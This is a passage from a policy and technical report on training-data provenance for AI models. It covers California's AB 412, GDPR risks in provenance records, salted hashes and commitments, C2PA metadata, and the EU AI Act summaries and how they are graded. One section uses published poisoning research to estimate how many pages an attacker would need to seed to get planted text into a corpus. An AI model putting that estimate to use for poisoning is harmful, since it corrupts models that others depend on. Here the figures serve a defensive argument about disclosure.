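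The amended bill also demanded less of small projects than EFF's letter suggests. It applied only to models with a commercial use, and exempted any model trained entirely on free public datasets. A startup that trained its model only on FineWeb or the Common Pile would have been exempt, but could have lost the exemption by adding a private dataset.

A registration number doesn't contain the text of a book, and under the bill, owners didn't have to supply a copy suitable for training. The developer could have asked for other necessary information, perhaps including a fingerprint, but searching for excerpts or altered images would still have required specialised software. The search also covered only the datasets and records that the developer still had, and the bill didn't require developers to keep their training data, so it could have rewarded them for deleting evidence.

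The bill did not become law. The California Senate Appropriations Committee held it back on 13 August, according to its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026). The California State Association of Counties' *Legislative Update* describes bills that failed to advance at that stage as "effectively dead" for the session. Supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

### What small and open projects have managed

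In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) offer evidence that disclosure is affordable. They reviewed five public summaries of training data, including those for Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM, and judged four adequate. They argue that if small teams can do this "without being overburdened", wealthy companies can too.

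This is good evidence that a small team can describe its datasets, but little evidence that it can identify individual works, as the original version of AB 412 would have required. The sample also includes only developers who chose to publish, and not all of them are small. Apertus had dozens of contributors and used up to 4,096 GPUs. Neither EFF's letter nor the article by Blankvoort and colleagues estimates the cost in money or hours, so both sides are still relying largely on opinion.

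*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, gives a better idea of what a smaller project can do. The project had a rule against training on answers written by leading commercial models, but an audit of its fine-tuning data found two places where such text had entered. The team also found that a Tamil translation of the Alpaca dataset listed a licence that permits commercial use, although the original's licence forbids it. Good records helped the team find this problem, but could not resolve whether the licence binds a model trained on the data. The paper argues that it doesn't, but acknowledges that this is not settled law.

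Small developers can also reuse other people's work. Anyone who downloads FineWeb gets the web address and capture date of every document at no extra cost, and anyone who uses the Common Pile benefits from two years of checking. The savings are smaller for a developer whose data comes from private crawls or many small suppliers.

### Recording now and reconstructing the past

Most of a provenance record costs almost nothing if the crawler saves it when it downloads the data. For an existing corpus, the cost depends on what the developer kept.

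A developer can easily add hashes later, but they show only what the corpus contains now. If the web addresses are missing, the developer can search Common Crawl for matching text, but it may find several copies and be unable to tell which one it used. If it kept the original crawl, the software and the random seed, it can rerun deduplication to recover the addresses of deleted copies. It can't recreate a lost receipt or contract, though the supplier may still have a copy.

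Past permissions are harder to recover. The Apertus team applied the robots.txt rules of January 2025 to pages from earlier years, which respects owners' wishes in 2025 but doesn't show whether they allowed crawling when the pages were collected. A lawsuit about a page copied in 2019 might depend on that year's rules, which the developer would have to look up in an archive. The team also treated text as usable if its site had gone offline or had no robots.txt file, so the owner of a defunct website had no way to object.

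Kandpal and colleagues note that the licences they recorded in late 2024 may have changed since. They also point out that Common Corpus doesn't keep full document-level licence information for all its sources, so a later user would have to repeat some of the checking. For an old corpus, a developer could start with the largest domains and purchased datasets, where each check covers the most text, and mark the rest as unknown. It could then leave the unknown documents out of the training data for its next model.

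## Protecting personal data and confidential sources

A detailed provenance record, like the corpus it describes, contains data about people. It can reveal more than the corpus because it links each piece of text to a place, a time and sometimes an author. Privacy law limits what a developer may keep in the record, and publishing it can help attackers as well as authors.

### What a record reveals without the text

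Suppose a woman describes her diagnosis on a patients' forum, under a username, and a crawler saves the post. The developer keeps the text private but publishes this entry:

| Field | Entry | What a stranger could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A thread in the forum's HIV section | Her probable diagnosis, and the full post if the page is still online |
| Username | rowan_k84 | Her accounts on other sites, one of which may show her real name |
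| Time of capture | 14 March 2026, 02:10 | Which archived copy to open if she has since deleted the post |
| Hash | SHA-256 hash of the post | Whether a text the stranger already has is the one in the corpus |

For text from the public web, a plain hash reveals almost as much as the page's address. Although nobody can reverse a hash, anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. A modern graphics card computes billions of SHA-256 hashes per second, so it could try every ten-digit phone number within seconds. A long post is impossible to guess from scratch, but someone could identify it by running the developer's extraction software on every page in a crawl from Common Crawl's public archive, hashing the results and looking for matches.

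### Finding one's own data

The same entry could help the woman use her rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them and, in many cases, have it erased. A developer has to find her post before it can tell her about it or erase it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, seems to favour keeping records partly for this reason. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend timestamps and an inventory of the data, and encourage developers to make it easier for people to exercise their rights. Developers may not have to notify people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Most people would then have to ask to find out whether their data is in a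 corpus.

The developer may not need her username to answer her request. She could supply the address of her post, and the GDPR doesn't require organisations to keep extra identifying details solely to handle such requests. But if she had written 300 posts, she would have to list them all. A compromise is to store a hash of each username, computed with a secret key. The developer could then find all her posts from her username, but a thief who stole the record without the key could not test guessed usernames against it.

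Records of training data also matter once a model has been trained. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, a developer must show that the chance of extracting people's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators can ask for documentation to support this. The EDPB also warned that unlawful use of personal data in training can affect whether later use of the model is lawful.

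### Collecting less

Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, organisations may process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. A developer should therefore be able to give a reason for each field it records. The web address and capture time are easy to justify because people need them to trace poisoned text and make removal requests, but a readable username is harder to justify.

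Records of filtering can themselves contain personal data. The EDPB suggests excluding websites that typically contain certain kinds of personal data, such as a patients' forum. A careful record of this filtering would list each rejected page and the reason, but "rejected: health information" beside a web address is itself health information. The developer could keep only the filter's version and the number of pages rejected from each domain, though an auditor would then find it harder to check individual decisions.

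The GDPR prohibits processing health data and other especially sensitive categories unless an exception applies. According to the EDPB's draft, an EU court ruling about search engines, *GC and Others*, may help developers who collect small amounts of such data incidentally, provided they take measures to prevent its collection and dissemination. Publishing an index of forum threads about HIV would be hard to reconcile with that condition.

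### Erasing an entry from a permanent log

When an erasure request succeeds, the developer must do more than delete the text from the corpus. The provenance record may have a row for every copy the pipeline removed as a duplicate, and lineage tables may link the text to synthetic exercises. The developer must also avoid collecting the text again in the next crawl. It could keep a keyed hash of the page's address on a list of pages to skip, although this means keeping a little data about the person to honour the request.

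Transparency logs are designed so that nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. The EDPB's final *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) address a similar problem with blockchains, which are shared logs that many computers copy and jointly maintain. The EDPB warns that if a blockchain's designers haven't planned for erasure, complying with data protection law may require deleting the whole chain, and that technical impossibility is no excuse. It advises against using a public blockchain unless public access is necessary.

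Some of these rules don't apply to a log that one organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB says the protective measures it recommends could still be useful there. A developer can best follow this advice by putting only the Merkle root of a corpus in the public log and keeping the entries elsewhere. The developer should also check what the signing tool adds. When a person signs through Sigstore, the public log normally includes their account's email address, so a company should sign with an automated service account instead.

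None of this removes what a model has already learned. Hohensinner and colleagues also observe that research on the origins of language models' data rarely addresses privacy, despite its importance.

### When a hash is personal data

A 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court helps answer whether a hash counts as personal data. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, that the SRB had not told them it would share their data.

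*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) summarises three findings from a case on the privacy rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR. A person's opinions are data about that person, and no further analysis of their content or effects is needed. Pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people concerned. However, the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collected the data could identify them, even if the recipient could not.

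The hash of the woman's post is therefore personal data for the developer, which has the post and its address. An auditor who receives only keyed hashes, without the key or the addresses, may hold no personal data, but one who receives the addresses can visit the pages. Even if the auditor can't identify her, that doesn't release the developer from its own duty to inform her.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, follows the ruling. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that whether data is anonymous depends on who holds it and what they can realistically do with it. The legal commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* adds that the test considers the recipient's position when data goes to an independent recipient, and everyone who might gain access when data is released publicly. Plain hashes of web pages would probably not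 count as anonymous if published.

The legal definition of personal data could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment under which data would not necessarily be personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that the Commission presented the amendment as taking account of the SRB ruling. The EDPB and the EDPS objected, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

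Member states rejected it. The Council of the EU announced their negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, and Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political groups were still far apart that month. For now, a developer should plan for the current definition.

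### Identity and location in Content Credentials

C2PA Content Credentials can bring personal data that the builder never asked for into a corpus. According to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025), a technical review by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon for the World Privacy Forum, the metadata can include latitude, longitude and altitude, exact times, the camera model, and a three-dimensional map of the scene. Viewers usually see a short label, but any system that handles the file can read all the unredacted metadata.

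C2PA moved creators' identities into a separate, optional assertion partly to avoid exposing people who are at risk. That assertion can link a file to a driving licence, a social media account or a digital wallet. In its own assessment of possible harms, quoted in the report, C2PA warns that governments could use certificates issued to citizens "to enforce suppression of speech or to persecute journalists". An expert who tested C2PA on an election observation mission raised a similar concern about metadata that identifies a smartphone and its owner.

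C2PA's safeguards are consent and redaction. C2PA advises software makers to get creators' clear consent before collecting data, but can't force them to. Redaction lets someone remove the location from a manifest while keeping, say, the camera details. It leaves a note that something was removed, which usually shows what kind of information it was. Editing actions such as cropping can't be redacted. C2PA acknowledges that redacted information may sometimes remain accessible.

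One way to recover a removed assertion is to guess its contents and check each guess against its hash, which has to remain in the signed claim for the signature to stay valid. If the assertion contained only coordinates rounded to about ten metres, a city of 1,000 square kilometres would have about ten million possible values. A computer could test them all in under a second unless the software had added a random value before hashing. Other details in the same assertion would make guessing harder.

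Saving every manifest in full therefore conflicts with data minimisation, although it preserves the best evidence. For the flood photograph, a corpus builder could check the signature, then delete the location and keep the claim, the signature and the photographer's choice about AI training. Deleting the location would not invalidate the signature. Builders should also be wary of favouring signed pictures, since photographers who leave credentials off may be the ones with the most reason to hide their identity.

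### Source lists as a guide for attackers

An attacker can use a published source list to find where planted text or images are likely to enter a corpus. Carlini and colleagues could work out which expired domains to buy because the datasets they studied were distributed as public lists of web addresses.

The comment experiments by Graf and colleagues suggest how much a detailed list might help an attacker. At the survival rates they measured, an attacker who already knew which pages accepted comments would have to post on about 6,300 of them to get 250 comments into the corpus. If a published record showed which pages had passed the filters before, and they all passed again, the attacker would have to post on only about 350.

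However, secrecy offers only limited protection, because Common Crawl is public, many developers publish their filters, and an attacker could run the filters on the crawl to produce a similar list. Secrecy also stops outside researchers, such as those who found the illegal images in LAION-5B, from inspecting the data. A reasonable compromise is to publish the list only after the developer has finalized the corpus, name domains instead of pages, and leave out the filters' scores. The developer should not announce the exact time of a future crawl, because an attacker could edit a page just before it.

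### Indexes that lead to illegal or sensitive material

A record of what was removed from a corpus can be more dangerous than a record of the corpus itself. If a developer removes illegal images and lists each address with the reason for removal, the list is a directory of illegal images. Deleting those rows may not solve the problem, because anyone with the old list can compare it with the new one. A publisher can hide the illegal entries by removing many harmless ones at the same time, and can give the exact addresses only to the police and authorised child-protection organisations.

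Lawful pages need care too. Europeans can sometimes have search engines remove results about them, such as an old article about a spent conviction. The article stays online but becomes hard to find by searching for the person's name. A public index of a corpus, searchable by name, could make it easy to find again. It could also make it easy to find home addresses or leaked medical files from pages that site owners have since taken down.

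### Six ways to disclose less

Developers can limit these risks by hiding part of the record, restricting who sees it, or publishing less detail:

| Method | What it still reveals | Whom people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Salted hashes | The number of entries and, to anyone given the salt, whether a text matches | The developer, to guard the salts and delete them on request |
| Commitments without disclosure | When the developer committed, and perhaps to how many items | The developer, to commit to accurate data |
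| One key per entry | The number and size of entries | The developer, to destroy every copy of a key |
| Queries through a trusted party | An answer to each question, and the question itself to the trusted party | The trusted party, to answer correctly and keep questions private |
| Auditor-only access | Whatever the auditor publishes | The auditor, to be competent, independent and discreet |
| Domain-level publication | Every site named, including people's personal sites | The developer, to count correctly |

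**Salted hashes.** A salt is a random value that the developer adds before hashing, so the entry for a document becomes

SHA-256(salt followed by document)

Nobody can test guesses about a document without its salt. Each document needs its own salt, because someone who learned a shared one could test guesses about every other entry. For 10 billion documents, 32-byte salts take up 320 gigabytes. When the developer deletes a document and its salt, the remaining hash is meaningless, but the Merkle tree and all other proofs still work. The EDPB considers a salted hash personal data while the salt exists. Its blockchain guidelines list salting as a protective measure but also advise against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain at all, which is another reason to publish only the root.

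Salting prevents an author from computing where a document would appear in a sorted tree, so the short proofs of absence stop working. A verifiable random function, a keyed hash whose owner can prove that the result was computed correctly, could restore them. Deleting salts also destroys evidence, and a developer facing a copyright claim might use privacy as an excuse to do so. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, so the developer should retain disputed entries.

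**Commitments without disclosure.** The EDPB prefers commitments that are "perfectly hiding", meaning that even unlimited computing power would not reveal the data. A salted SHA-256 hash doesn't meet this standard, but a Pedersen commitment does:

C = gᵐ × hʳ

Here *m* is the document's hash treated as a number, *r* is a random number, and *g* and *h* are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group. Every other possible *m* has some *r* that gives the same *C*, so *C* alone contains no information about the document. The developer can't use this to switch documents, because finding a second matching pair is infeasible if nobody knows how *g* and *h* are related. A large quantum computer could find such a pair, which would weaken the commitment as evidence but would not expose the document.

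This method suits confidential suppliers as well as personal data. A developer that treats its contracts as trade secrets could publish a commitment to each supplier's name and terms before training, then reveal *m* and *r* to a court years later. Without the random number, a rival could hash the names of a few hundred likely suppliers and look for a match. However, the public learns almost nothing about the data until the developer reveals the contents.

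The developer can encrypt each row of the record with a separate key and destroy that key when someone asks for their data to be erased. This is most useful for backups, where finding and deleting a single row among thousands of archive files is slow. Destroying the key doesn't help if someone has already decrypted and copied the row, and nobody outside the company can confirm that no copy of the key survives. The European Data Protection Board points out that even the best encryption will eventually become breakable. The method is therefore better for private records with a fixed lifetime than for a permanent public log.

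A trusted party, such as a regulator or nonprofit, could hold the record and tell people whether a particular page is in it. This would probably be the most useful option for the woman on the forum, but a former partner could submit her username and learn that she had posted about HIV. The service should therefore require people to prove they control an account before it answers questions about that account. It should also limit queries so that no one can test millions of usernames. Merkle proofs would let people check a positive answer without trusting the service.

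People may also want to hide what they search for. Have I Been Pwned, a website that checks whether passwords have leaked, receives only the first five characters of a password's hash and returns every entry that begins with them. If an index of 10 billion training documents used this method, each reply would contain about 9,500 hashes, or roughly 300 kilobytes, and the operator couldn't tell which one the person wanted. But anyone could obtain the full list of hashes by requesting all of the roughly one million possible beginnings, so the method isn't safe for unsalted hashes of sensitive posts.

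**Auditor-only access.** An auditor can examine the complete record, including rejected pages and supplier contracts, without publishing any of it. Giving the auditor a copy would create another target for thieves, so it is safer for the auditor to work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system like those hospitals use for patient data. Radanliev and colleagues designed their bill of materials for such environments. It has fields for the conditions of access to training data and for how the operator made each released result less revealing, for example by rounding or suppressing small numbers. Individuals gain little from an audit unless they can ask the auditor to look for their data.

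**Domain-level publication.** Listing each domain with its number of documents hides individual threads and needs no cryptography. This works well for a newspaper but exposes people whose domain is their own name, or whose blogging platform puts usernames in the first part of the address. The developer can combine all of a platform's blogs into one entry and group small personal sites together. Page counts are a poor way to choose which sites to group, because one person's blog may have thousands of pages. A domain can also be sensitive in itself, as with a forum for a rare disease.

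These methods work better together. The developer could publish totals for large domains and one Merkle root, keep the salted entries private, and let a regulator answer individual questions. The woman could then find her post and have it removed without the developer publishing the thread's address.

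## What developers must disclose now and what they have published

The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require developers to publish only a short description of their training data, mostly in words and broad ranges. Neither law requires a Merkle root or a searchable index of the data.

### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used at every stage of training. This applies even if they release the model openly. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must fill in.

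The first of the form's three sections identifies the developer and model and gives the size of the training data in very broad ranges. For text, the developer chooses between under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The 154 billion tokens of the German Commons and the 5.9 trillion used for *Olmo 3* would both fall in the middle range, although the second is 38 times the size of the first. The third section describes how the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

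The second section covers the sources, and the detail it requires depends on how the developer got the data. Suppose a local newspaper wants to know whether a model learned from its articles:

| How the articles reached the developer | What the developer must disclose | What the newspaper can learn |
|---|---|---|
| In a large public dataset, such as Common Crawl | The dataset's name and a link | Whether its pages are in the dataset, but not whether they survived filtering |
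| In a smaller public dataset | A general description | Very little |
| Through the developer's own crawler | The crawler's name, behaviour and dates, the kinds of site it visited, and the domains that supplied the most content | Whether its site is among the largest sources |
| Under a licence from a publisher | That it has licensed data, and whether this is text, images, audio or video | Nothing new, since it knows about its own licences |
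| From another private supplier | The dataset's name if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Little, unless the dataset is well known |
| As exercises that a model wrote from the articles | The model's name, or a description of it | Nothing about the source articles |

A public dataset counts as "large" if it exceeds 3% of all the public datasets of the same type that the developer used. This threshold is so high that a developer with 15 trillion tokens of public text could include all of Books3 without having to name it. At 130,000 tokens per book, Books3 would contain about 26 billion tokens, or 0.17% of the total.

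The template also treats Common Crawl's snapshots as public datasets. A developer that downloads them doesn't have to list any domains, while one that crawls the same pages itself must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The European Commission recommends that developers answer rights holders' questions about unlisted domains, but doesn't require it.

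Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) calls much of the template "watered down". Open Future, a think tank, had drafted its own version with the Mozilla Foundation. That draft required a list of the top 5% of domains, or 100,000, with separate counts for text, images and video. The Commission chose a larger share but asked for it "in a representative manner across all modalities", which a developer could read as permission to publish one combined list. Open Future worries that text sites would crowd out the sources of images and video. If the developer measures in bytes, video sites could instead crowd out text sites, because 44,000 hours of video at one gigabyte per hour take up as much space as FineWeb's text. The template doesn't explain how to compare text, images and video.

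The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. These summaries may omit information if the developer explains why it is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that keeps training a model on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

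The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the developer used a particular work. The newspaper would have to pursue that question itself, through mediation or the courts.

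### California's twelve topics

AB 2013, also called the Training Data Transparency Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a summary that covers twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, as a range or estimate
4. the types of data
5. whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent
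6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
9. how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. when the developer collected it
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It covers systems released since 2022 and, unlike the EU rules, gives no extra time for older ones. It doesn't require a list of domains.

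Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), lawyers at Morrison Foerster, point out in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that the duty extends to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model. The law sets no penalty of its own, but they discuss possible enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law. xAI is challenging the law in court.

A yes to the copyright question reveals almost nothing, because most web pages are under copyright and any developer that trains on the web can truthfully give that answer. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) gives OpenAI's statement as an example of vagueness. The statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human labelling and user data, but copyright holders can't tell from it whether the company used their work.

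### From five summaries to 80

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the EU duty took effect. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), the model's documentation had only one sentence about its training data, which mentions "information that is publicly available on the internet", information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. Google and Mistral wrote slightly longer passages for Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral's largest new model, but neither company named any datasets.

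In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries and found four. They also found a Microsoft document about the Phi-4 model that closely resembled the template. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI had not published summaries. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement began. Blankvoort's research group at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 in AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, and thought another 20 models should have had one. A later count, in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 missing, including 14 for Google models. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the increase.

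The count of missing summaries is less certain than the count of published ones, because a model built on another may not need a full summary of its own. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be lawful if Luna is Sol's base model.

### How the lab grades summaries

The grading method comes from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They split the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives contact details and whether those details lead to a specific office. Each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1. Each question also has a weight from 1 to 25, depending on how much a missing answer would matter. The percentage for a group of questions is

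100 × (sum of weight × score) / (sum of weights)

The sums leave out questions that don't apply. If two questions apply, with weights of 25 and 1, a developer that answers only the less important one scores about 4%.

The transparency grade reflects whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find, open and understand them. A different team might have graded somewhat differently, because the researchers chose the weights and, for the first five summaries, one person did the scoring and another verified it. The researchers are also not fully independent of the template's other critics, because Gahntz works for Mozilla, whose foundation helped write Open Future's proposal.

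By August the lab had graded 38 summaries, most of them around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. In the lab's *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), a C means a score of 50% to 59%. Of the 64 summaries in the later table, 46 received a C or C+ for transparency, and 27 received a D+ or worse for usefulness. The table below gives some examples:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
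|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Some of the faults the AI Accountability Lab found in August would make it very hard to trace a document. Most developers named Common Crawl but not the snapshots they used, so nobody could look up which pages they had downloaded. No developer listed the domains it had crawled. Mistral didn't name its crawlers, and a site owner can't block a crawler in robots.txt without knowing its name.

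Other summaries were ambiguous. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content but didn't say whether it had used them for the model in question. Google covered whole families of models with a single document, even where the models' training differed significantly. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material.

The lab also had trouble finding the summaries, partly because no official register exists. Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* collects the published answers into one dataset. For Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Maynard had to extract the completed template from the source code of an interactive web page.

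In August the lab found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. The lab's later list adds ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, but has nothing from Alibaba or Moonshot.

AI companies also scored poorly on training data in Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they disclose about their models. Orr notes that in the December 2025 edition, the composition of training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, particularly how they acquired the data. IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, while the average was about 40. Yet the lab's later list of missing summaries includes those for four of IBM's Granite models.

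### Phi-4 and Apertus compared

Microsoft's document for Phi-4 and the Swiss AI Initiative's summary for Apertus follow roughly the same outline. Blankvoort and colleagues gave them these transparency scores:

| Part of the summary | Phi-4 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| The document as a whole | 87% | 87% |
| General information | 71% | 75% |
| Public datasets | 4% | 100% |
| Private datasets | 54% | 100% |
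| Scraped data | 0% | 100% |
| User data | 0% | 100% |
| Synthetic and other data | 9% | 100% |
| Opt-outs and illegal content | 52% | 100% |

The Microsoft and Apertus documents are almost equal except on questions about where the data came from. When asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the follow-up questions on user data. The Apertus team filled in every field and marked the sections that didn't apply. Microsoft had not labelled its document as an EU summary, however, and the researchers were unsure whether it was meant as one.

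A developer can score 100% without disclosing much, because the grades measure how well it completed the form. The researchers gave Apertus no usefulness score for scraped data because none of those questions applied. Presumably the team had used existing datasets and done no crawling of its own. If so, a plain "no" was enough for full marks. Bria 3.2, an image generator, received an A for usefulness although its summary describes only licensed data, about which the template asks very little.

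The researchers asked the four developers with labelled summaries to discuss the results, but only the Apertus team had replied by the time the researchers wrote their paper. The team accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account next time, but the summary for its next version, Apertus v1.5, received a B+ for transparency, down from an A.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes supervision before then as very cooperative. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers.

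Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said these included developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions, but she didn't name them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

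The law requires companies to answer such requests. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, so the office has a fairly simple way to deal with missing summaries. Vague summaries may be harder to penalise, since the template often asks only for a "general description". Open Future predicted in 2025 that a company could satisfy the question on illegal content by writing that it had used "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms".

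### What a list of sources leaves out

Orr argues that even a complete list of sources would show what a dataset contains but not why. Companies don't disclose how their crawlers find new pages or prioritise them, and research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr adds that dataset documentation usually presents a messy series of decisions as a tidy plan, which hides where someone could have objected.

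The *CuraWeb* experiments support part of this argument, because changing the filtering rules almost tripled the size of a corpus drawn from the same source. Someone studying which dialects or communities a filter removes would need the rules and the reasons for them. Orr's objection is weaker for copyright. A novelist mainly wants to know whether a developer used her book and where the developer got the copy, and she can act on that without knowing why the book was chosen.

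Open Future suspects that the lists of top domains might also disappoint because all the large developers pretrain on more or less the same public data, which would make their lists nearly identical. Publishing them would then reveal no trade secrets but would make the similarity hard to ignore, which may be one reason companies have held back. No company had published such a list by August 2026, so this remains a guess.

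### No hashes, no signatures and no way to check

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares the summaries that policymakers want to nutrition labels. A laboratory can check a food's label by analysing the food, but outsiders usually can't examine a private training corpus to check its summary. Maynard observes that when a developer answers "no" about crawled data or user data, nothing external confirms the answer.

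The EU template requires a link to each large public dataset, but it doesn't require a hash, a signature, or anything that ties the summary to the finished model. California's twelve topics don't include any of these either.

The lab's grades don't establish that a summary is accurate, because its evaluators assume that an answer is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. A developer could therefore get an A+ for a summary that is clear and complete but false. A false statement does carry some risk, because an employee or a lawsuit might expose it, and the Commission expects summaries to be accurate.

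Developers that want to disclose more can use the optional comment boxes in the current template. One of these could hold the Merkle root of the corpus.

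## What more regulators could demand

Developers can choose whether to put a Merkle root in the comment box of their EU summary. Regulators could make this compulsory, or demand more, up to proof that a model was trained only on the declared data.

### Five possible duties

| Duty | Possible for the largest models? | Who could check | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep internal records | Yes | A regulator, after a complaint or at random | A record-keeping rule and a right to demand the records |
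| Publish a commitment when releasing a model | Yes | Anyone can detect later changes, but outsiders can't detect omissions | A rule requiring publication |
| Give auditors access to the records | Yes, though auditors could repeat only some steps | A regulator's staff or approved auditors | A right to inspect, with a duty of confidentiality |
| Answer queries about single works | Yes for exact and close copies, but not for rewritten text | The person asking, with an auditor to test the answer "no" | A right to an answer by a deadline |
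| Prove that training used nothing undeclared | No | A specialist with access to evidence from the training run | A power to block models that lack proof |

A rule on internal records should list the required fields, so that a phrase like "public web data" isn't enough. It can also weaken the incentive to keep poor records by making a missing record count against the developer. Similarly, a bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would have courts presume that a developer used a work if evidence makes that plausible, unless the developer shows otherwise.

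Training a large model takes months, so a developer that commits only at release may have learned by then that one of its datasets was pirated, and could leave it out of the tree. It would be better to require developers to publish the root in a public log before training starts and refer to it at release. A developer could still cheat, but it would have to decide to earlier, when it knew less about what someone might investigate.

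Requiring developers to give auditors access would probably achieve the most for the effort, since auditors can test the records without publishing the developer's sources. Someone would first have to write a standard for these audits.

An answer about whether a single work was used in training is only as reliable as the search behind it. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood of this being the full number "seems rather fanciful to me". The copyright holders could challenge Meta's answer in court, but most authors who received an unconvincing "no" could not afford to.

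Requiring developers to prove that they used no other data would currently amount to a ban on large models, since researchers have tested the most practical method only on models of up to two billion parameters. Regulators could prepare for such a requirement by making developers save checkpoints, training code and the order of the training data, so that investigators could apply better methods to old models later.

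### xAI's case against California

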